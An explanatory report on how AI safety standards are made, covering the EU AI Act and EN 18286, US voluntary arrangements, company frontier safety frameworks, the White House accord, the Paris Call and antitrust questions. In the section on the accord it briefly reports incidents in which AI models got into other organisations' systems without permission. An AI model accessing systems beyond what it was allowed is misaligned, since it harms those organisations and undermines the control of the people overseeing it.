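# How universities, companies and governments make AI safety standards, help firms comply and inform the public

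## What AI safety standards are and who makes them

AI safety standards are written agreements on how to build, test and manage artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. Companies, universities, standards committees and government bodies all help make them. Firms mostly use them when a law or a customer gives them a duty that is too vague to act on.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. Article 9 requires a firm that sells such software in the EU to run a risk management system. The firm must identify the risks its product poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk "acceptable". Engineers need more detail than that. For example, they need to know whether to compare how often the software shortlists men and women,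 which applications to test it on and how many, and whether the firm can sell the product if the two rates differ by four percentage points. Legislators left such details to technical experts, who write them down in standards.

### Process, measurement and performance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the main international standards bodies, define a standard narrowly. It is a document that its drafters agree by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi keep to that definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, but observe that industry groups and government institutes now publish guidance and tests that often serve the same purpose. It is therefore more useful to define a standard as any agreed written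 specification of how to make, test or manage something, whoever agreed it. Under either definition, a standard is voluntary until a law or contract relies on it.

Process standards describe the steps a firm takes and the records it keeps. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing the risks of AI, including harmful bias. A firm that sells recruitment software could follow it faithfully, have the records to show an inspector, and still sell software that marks down women, because a process standard governs how the firm works rather than how its product behaves.

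Testing how the product behaves requires a measurement standard. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, sets out statistical measures of bias and methods for treating it, though Roberts and Ziosi point out that it was not written for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It may therefore not suit the ranking software if that software runs on such a model. Much measurement work uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. In October 2026 Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem in partnership with CAISSI, the US government's AI institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it should help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry.

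A performance standard sets the benchmark score that counts as good enough. The clearest examples come from outside AI. In the US road safety agency's crash tests, a car fails if the readings from the dummy inside exceed a set limit. AI has very few such standards. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Fairness may continue to lack a standard because people disagree about what a fair outcome is, discrimination law varies from country to country, and a fairer model may be less accurate. Choosing the required score is therefore a moral decision as well as a technical one.

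Firms also have less reason to adopt safety standards than many other kinds. Railway companies adopt a common gauge without much prompting because trains that fit only one company's track lose business, but a firm gains no such reward from a standard that reduces harm to third parties. Roberts and Ziosi explain that firms usually adopt these standards only under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation.

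### Three jobs and the parties that can do them

AI safety standards require three kinds of work. The first is writing the standards. The second is helping firms meet them by training staff, giving advice and checking the work. The third is telling the public which systems are dangerous and what the evidence is. An organisation that is good at one kind of work may be badly placed to do another.

Companies have the models, the engineers who know them best, and the money. Their advantage is greatest with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because outsiders can examine these models only as far as the developer allows. Several developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, because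 they have a stake in the results.

Universities know how to design a test that measures what it is meant to, choose a large enough sample, and tell a real effect from noise. They also teach the people whom companies and governments hire. They have some independence from the companies, though how much depends on who pays for the research. Their weakness is that they cannot compel a company to give them access to its models.

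Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. Their staff can work with classified information, such as details about weapons, that a university could not obtain or publish. Governments can also legally require companies to cooperate, though not all do. The US institute, CAISI, works with American companies on a voluntary basis. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. It can inspect and fine a company that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, and charge it for each day it refuses to cooperate.

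Formal standards bodies work through national delegations, public comment on drafts, and votes, so competitors and foreign governments have some reason to accept the results. World Trade Organization rules add weight to international standards by encouraging countries to base their technical regulations on them, with broad exceptions. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who generally said these bodies have a strong reputation among governments and industry. The experts also described low adoption of AI standards, problems with participation, trouble with subjects that involve value judgments, and difficulty keeping up with the technology. Based on these interviews, Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should handle well-established problems and leave the newest technical ones to more agile partners. Their case study was bias in language models, and they do not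 claim that it represents every kind of risk.

In practice, universities, companies and governments share these jobs. NIST, the US measurement agency that houses CAISI, writes its AI guidance for industry, academia and non-profit groups, among others (NIST, 2026). By August 2027, each EU country must have a running "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which a firm can test a system before selling it.

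### The EU AI Act as amended in 2026

The Act regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose AI models by what they can do. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). Its provider must manage risk, keep records, provide for human oversight and meet several other requirements. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. However the model is later used, its provider must document it and, if it is one of the most powerful models, test it for serious risks and report incidents. If the recruitment firm builds on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the firm will get.

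Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must go through a conformity assessment, a check that the product or process meets the requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently need an outside inspector, so the recruitment firm will do its own assessment.

A firm can make that check far safer for itself by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Commission makes a request, a European standards body writes a draft, the draft goes out for enquiry and then to a vote, and the body publishes the result. The last step, citation in the EU's Official Journal, gives the standard its legal effect. From then on, authorities presume that a firm following the standard meets the legal duties it covers,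 which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the product must show that it doesn't comply.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Its first cited standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took effect in October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Before doing so, it should consider whether a standard is late because it is technically complex, according to the Act's recitals (Springlex, 2024).

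General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Their providers can instead use the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from 2025, to show that they meet the Act, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, when firms would have had almost no standards to follow. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

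| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duties on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
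| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The recruitment firm thus gained sixteen months, and possibly more, because the amended Act exempts any system already on the market before the rules start to apply until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their providers must comply by August 2030. The amendment also softened the literacy duty, so firms must now support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

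### The voluntary approach in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and most AI safety standards there are voluntary, although California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The main federal body is CAISSI, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Speaking about its predecessor in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. As of early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News'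 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same report put CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISSI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### From 2017 to the government institutes

ISO and IEC set up the first international committee on AI standards, SC 42, in 2017. Much of its early work went into basics such as agreeing on definitions. CEN and CENELEC founded their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that sorts a firm's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

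When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the people drafting AI standards had mostly been thinking of systems built for one task. Their documents were a poor fit for a single model that could write code, give medical advice and sort job applications. Governments also wanted to know what the newest models could do before millions of people were using them, and standards committees, which take years to agree on a text, were too slow to tell them. In November 2023, around a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, and other governments followed. A month later, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for which firms can seek certification.

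The governments have since renamed their institutes as their priorities changed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, a change that NIST (2025) attributed to the President's direction. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

### Who should lead

People disagree about who should lead in setting AI safety standards. Some want companies to write the standards first, since they know the technology and can revise a document in weeks. Others prefer open technical committees, where rival interests have to agree on a text they can all accept. A third group favours public authorities, arguing that only a government can both compel companies to comply and answer to voters for the result. A fourth would leave the drafting and checking to independent scientists, who have the skill to judge a model and,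 ideally, no stake in the result.

These views part on five questions, most of which evidence can at least narrow:

- Does company influence change what the standards say? The fear is regulatory capture, the bending of rules towards the interests of those they are meant to bind.
- Can universities judge companies that fund them and control access to the models?
- Do companies do what the standards ask, particularly when nobody compels them?
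- What helps a company comply, and who should certify that it has? The candidates include the firm itself, the state, and third-party assessors, meaning people or bodies independent of the developer that check a model or a company's safety practices.
- Who should inform the public about the risks, and what does informing people achieve?

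## The view that companies should write the standards first

People who want companies to write the first standards argue mainly that a developer learns what a new model can do while still training it, whereas outsiders have to wait until the developer gives them access. The view's main supporters are the largest developers, the current US administration, and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the developers work out common safety practices. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

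When the White House asked for advice on its AI plans, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote, "The science of AI security and safety is still nascent." *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), a letter about a testing standard that NIST was planning, compares general-purpose models with software that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray. Testers can list in advance what to check in the diagnostic software because it takes one kind of input and gives one of a few answers, but a general-purpose model accepts almost any request, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might be able to do. On this view, somebody has to try tests on real models, drop the misleading ones and write down the rest. At present, only the developers can do that with models they have not released.

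Supporters also fear that an early law would lock in bad methods. The first company safety frameworks date from late 2023, and by mid-2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each issued a second version, in some cases changing which risks it covered. A law that copied the 2023 versions would already have needed amending. This argument is strong against laws that specify the tests themselves, but weaker against a law like the EU AI Act, which sets out a duty and leaves the detail to standards. However, the EU then had to postpone its high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

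The argument from access also has a limit. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, accepts that the government lacks the models, methods and specialist staff. But she says it could acquire them and test models on its own. If she is right, the companies' advantage reflects who holds the models today and could shrink.

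The companies argue that practice should come first and law should build on it, but few of them ask to decide alone. The Forum says that only the government has the intelligence needed to judge some weapons risks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, calls for democratic decisions on AI and for a compulsory government evaluation before release. Khan notes that the evaluator could not block a release under OpenAI's plan, whereas Anthropic proposed the same month that the government should be able to.

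### How a company safety framework works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks of its six members as they stood in June 2025. The frameworks cover only extreme risks. A risk belongs in a framework if the model adds to what people can already do with other tools, the harm could be very large, there is a plausible way for it to happen, and it could happen too fast to stop or reverse. In practice, the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in dangerous ways. The biased recruitment software described in the previous section would not fit any of these categories.

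Meta's framework shows how the parts fit together. Take the danger that someone uses a model to develop a biological weapon.

1. **Scenario.** The company and outside experts work out how an attacker might proceed and where a model would help. Forum members call this threat modelling.
2. **Threshold.** The company names an ability that the scenario depends on. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology". A model that has it might enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards.
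3. **Test.** The company checks whether the model has the ability. The Forum lists several kinds of test, including comparisons of the model's ability with a reference point, tests of the steps that hold attackers back, and simulations of the threat.
4. **Response.** If the model crosses the threshold, the company judges how much risk would remain in the release it plans. Meta rates this risk moderate, high or critical. Across the Forum's members, the possible responses include stronger safeguards, a restricted release, or a pause until the safeguards are good enough.

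The rating depends on whether Meta offers the model as a closed service, gives it a limited release, or publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. A model that is acceptable as a closed service might be unacceptable as a download, because a company can change or withdraw a service but cannot recall copies of the weights.

Forum members value this "if-then" structure because it commits them in advance to act when a warning sign appears, without requiring them to build safeguards years too early. It also relies heavily on judgment. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from records of how often components fail, but AI developers have little such history, so their estimates are mostly qualitative. Two companies could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model has "PhD level" ability.

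They also disagree about what to compare a model with. A company can compare every model with the tools people had at a fixed date, such as 2023. That keeps the standard steady, but a careful company may hold back a model while a rival sells something just as dangerous. Or it can count only the marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that this allows "risk creep". Suppose a company may release any model that raises the chance of a successful attack by less than 5 percent over what existing tools allow. Ten releases in a row that each add 4 percent would all pass, and together they would raise the chance by almost half.

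| Company | How it treated existing tools and rivals' models in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Looked for a "material" increase over public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | Used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment; could reconsider its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, but would stay more cautious than the rival and press for regulation |
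| Google | Could adjust its security level if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had caused no severe harm |
| Meta | Looked for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not achieve |
| Microsoft | Looked for an increase over existing tools, including models with downloadable weights |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable ones, but only if it confirmed that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the rival |

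Several of these companies left themselves room to do less if their rivals did less. Google explained that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". The companies' own documents thus contain a good argument for a shared standard. How much the frameworks require of companies and whether companies keep to them are separate questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the first.

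### From company practice to a general standard

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The first of the Forum's three listed tasks is to identify best practices and support standards, and the other two are research and information sharing. Some of its work is finding where members already agree. For example, Google's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds" serve the same purpose. The Forum's reports compare such terms and describe the members' common method, which gives a standards committee a starting point. The Forum's series on frameworks covers thresholds, tests of what models can do, safeguards, and outside assessments.

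The Forum has tried to get this material into formal standards. In its September 2025 letter, it asked NIST to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models to the planned testing standard, to draw that guidance from the Forum's reports, and to send the draft to SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. It also asked NIST to say more about how to measure marginal risk. Three months earlier, the Forum had called the choice of baseline an open question and had described risk creep. The Forum's reasoning is sensible, since a model that gives people only information they could find in a library adds little danger. Still, a standard that favoured marginal risk would settle an argument in which the companies have an interest.

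The most direct attempt to write a general standard began in June 2026 with the project INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS is a committee that develops information technology standards. It is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which oversees the US system of voluntary standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The standard is meant to cover the whole process of managing risk from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including the risk that they help someone create cyber or biological threats.

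ANSI did not say whose text the committee would start from. But the scope is close to that of the company frameworks, and the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, promoted the project, saying it would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". ANSI also scheduled a public session on the project for July 2026, with Meserole moderating and experts from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The project will test the companies' argument that practice has to come first. If they are right, the committee should be able to turn three years of that practice into requirements that a firm outside the Forum could follow and an outsider could check.

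### The White House accord

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, and by July officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releases (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum,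 did not sign.

Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
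3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The passage on hacking follows recent incidents at AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Supporters of company-led standards can cite the passage as proof that companies can respond quickly to a new risk, though critics can reply that the companies' own controls had just failed.

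*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it chose to search its records for hacking attempts once a month, an auditor could give it a clean report for doing so, even if monthly searches were far too infrequent. Khan makes a similar criticism of the yearly audits in OpenAI's blueprint, which would check a company against its own framework.

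The four points also don't specify what makes an auditor independent, how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back, or whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. The accord creates no legal duty, though its signers say it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected competitors to enforce it. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have the skill to spot each other's lapses, but they would need to see inside each other's companies, and the four points give them no right to do so.

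In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not say who might sit on it.

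The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and three of them were already planning a permanent body to do this. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers and investment firms regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would then lack much of FINRA's authority, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency,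 the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, a different group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations as the first signers on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine states, including Japan and the United Kingdom. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord. The United States did not sign the Paris Call.

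The Paris Call gives public authorities a much larger role. Its signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. Companies may still write the first draft, but a government has to accept it. The signers also agree to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare them. The accord's four points don't provide for publication. Under the Paris Call, developers also commit to maintaining ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and governments commit to offering safe channels for employees who report serious risks.

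However, the Paris Call's wording on outside checks is looser than the accord's in one respect. Its general commitment mentions "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but developers commit only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could cite that wording to justify carrying on as before. The accord's provision for an auditor has no such qualification. The Paris Call also has no deadlines, and it depends on standards that do not yet exist in many countries.

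### Antitrust law

Companies that write standards together have to talk to their competitors, and antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

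Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. US courts generally judge a common technical standard by its overall effect on competition, but they are much harsher on rivals who agree to hold back their products. A shared method for testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen looks fairly safe legally. A shared threshold above which no company releases a model is harder to defend, because it is also an agreement to keep products off the market. Companies can therefore do a good deal of useful work without a waiver, but they may need legal protection to agree on release thresholds, which matter most in a race because they would stop a careful company from losing out to a careless one.

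An open process lowers the risk. INCITS invites outsiders to take part, and each company decides for itself whether to follow the resulting standard. A government can also explain in advance which kinds of cooperation it considers lawful. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to a formal exemption. Guidance seems the better first step, because an exemption broad enough to cover joint decisions about releases could also protect an agreement that served only to raise the companies' profits.

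### Smaller developers

Large companies can also write rules that suit themselves and that smaller firms then have to accept. In August 2026 the White House discussed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that it had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. Small developers that had not seen the thresholds could hardly object to them or prepare to meet them.

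Supporters' first reply is that small firms can now join the drafting and use the results. INCITS is open to them, and several companies far smaller than OpenAI signed the Paris Call, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. Small firms also do not have to write a safety framework from scratch. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, has placed a template in the public domain, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which follows the EU's Code of Practice and leaves blanks for a developer to fill in. However, a firm that cannot spare an engineer for months of meetings benefits less from an invitation to a committee, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described problems with participation in the formal bodies.

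The other reply is that these standards apply only to the most advanced models, which few small firms make. OpenAI's blueprint promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. Khan answers that audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" just as a startup was about to catch up with the leaders. A yearly audit that costs a large developer little could take a large share of a new competitor's budget. The burden will depend on where the threshold is set and who pays for the checks, and OpenAI's blueprint doesn't settle either question.

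## The view that open technical committees should write the standards

Supporters of open technical committees think that everyone a standard affects should be able to help draft it, and that the drafters should keep revising until no important group still has a serious objection. They want to avoid documents like the White House framework, which outsiders could not read. The main supporters are the standards bodies themselves: CEN and CENELEC in Europe, ISO and IEC internationally, and national bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). They have a financial stake in this approach, since national bodies sell the finished standards and BSI also sells training and certification.

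The practical argument for open committees is that firms will use rules that people like their own engineers helped to write. A company engineer on the committee can warn that a proposed test would take a year to run, and a consumer advocate can point out that it ignores older users. Each has to persuade the other, so the final text should protect people and be practical for firms to follow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* makes this claim about harmonised standards, which it says "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice".

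Committees also produce one text for many countries. CEN and CENELEC have members in the 27 EU states and seven other countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Once they adopt a European standard, each member has to publish it unchanged as a national standard and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, remove any national standard that conflicts with it. A firm that sells recruitment software in Lisbon and Oslo can then follow the same document in both cities. European committees can also adopt an international standard in full, which spares firms a second set of rules.

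The political argument for open committees is that no single company or government can decide what a standard says. National delegations vote on the text, so a company or government that dislikes a clause has to win over delegations from several countries. The European Commission can request a standard and can refuse to cite it, but its officials do not write it. How much this protects the public depends on who fills the delegations, because voting by country does little to restrain large companies if they employ most of the experts.

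### From a request to a cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard for the AI Act that has gone through the whole process. The process began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists them, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The joint committee responsible, JTC 21, divides its work among five working groups. It approved the quality management project in October 2024 and gave it to the group on operational aspects.

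A working group drafts by consensus, which in standards bodies means general agreement, with no important interest still opposing the text on a point of substance. It doesn't require unanimity, so one company or campaign group cannot block a standard forever, but the others have to try to resolve its objections, which can take a long time. In late 2025 the experts drafting the risk management standard had more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of their text. But the quality management group agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

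The draft then went to public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Anyone in a member country could comment through the national standards body, even if they didn't belong to it. The national bodies had the same twelve weeks to vote on the draft and send their own comments. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 other organisations that could comment because they had partner or liaison status with JTC 21. They included trade unions, consumer groups and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

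After the enquiry, the drafters revised the text and the national bodies voted again. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, records that this formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation in the EU's Official Journal to 14 October. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. Its officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as observers so they can spot problems earlier.

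The whole process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request, and two years from the start of the project.

### How to get a seat

An academic or a company engineer applies to the national standards body to join a technical committee. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's committee on AI, for example, has 28 delegates, who can take part in both JTC 21 and the international committee, SC 42. Delegates help decide their country's comments and votes, and the national body can nominate them to a working group.

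A consumer advocate can take the same route or work through ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, instead sent representatives to JTC 21 in national delegations, which can vote, unlike liaison organisations.

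Universities and charities, like small firms, may find it hard to spare someone for a committee. StandICT, an EU programme, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts working on digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each. That covers travel and some time but not a long absence from another job. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, calls for more funding and simpler access.

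The committees are also less open than their supporters suggest. Drafts are confidential until the enquiry, by which time much of the bargaining is over. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What EN 18286 requires

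EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records that a firm uses to make sure its products meet their requirements. In ISO 9001, the general standard that many manufacturers follow, those requirements include what customers expect. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants quickly might please employers, but under EN 18286 it would be poor quality if it unlawfully marked women down.

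Under the draft that went to enquiry in October 2025, the recruitment firm would first have to list the AI systems that its procedures cover and the legal requirements that apply to each, then write a compliance strategy. To show that it meets each of the Act's main requirements, such as human oversight or data governance, the firm could use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification from the Commission, another standard, or its own technical solution.

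During development, the firm would check that the software meets its requirements and that those requirements suit its purpose. It would need procedures for managing data, suppliers and later changes to the system. After the sale it would have to monitor the software's performance, report serious incidents and correct failures. These duties connect Article 17 with Article 72, on monitoring, and Article 73, on incident reporting. The draft also has an annex with guidance on consulting the people a system affects about their fundamental rights, but firms would not have to follow it.

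EN 18286 is a process standard, so the recruitment firm could not use it to decide whether a gap of four percentage points between men and women is acceptable. It also does not replace standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) describe it in *EN 18286*, a presentation for BSI, as the hub that connects those other standards. None of these is finished yet, so a firm that follows EN 18286 today gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but has to work out for itself how to meet those requirements.

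### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

EU policy favors international standards where they fit, but the Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on AI management, did not match those of the AI Act.

The main difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly as a whole, whereas EN 18286 concerns whether each AI system complies with the Act from design to retirement. Naderi and colleagues find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 about a legal compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a firm select controls from a list. Smith points out that a harmonised standard cannot leave such choices to the provider. If it did, two firms could claim the same legal protection after doing quite different things.

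A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can build on that work. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, staff and record-keeping, and find the biggest gaps in the controls on individual systems. JTC 21 also put ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry for adoption as a European standard, though not as the one that supports Article 17.

Still, the episode weakens the argument that committees give firms one set of rules across borders. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC. An international committee writes for countries with very different AI laws or none, so its standards are unlikely to fit any one law closely. The EU chose standards that fit its own law more closely, and a firm that sells worldwide may now have to follow both management standards.

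### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, and sources disagree about the new one the Commission set. The European Parliament gives August 2025, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat, gives August 2026. Only one standard, EN 18286, met the later date.

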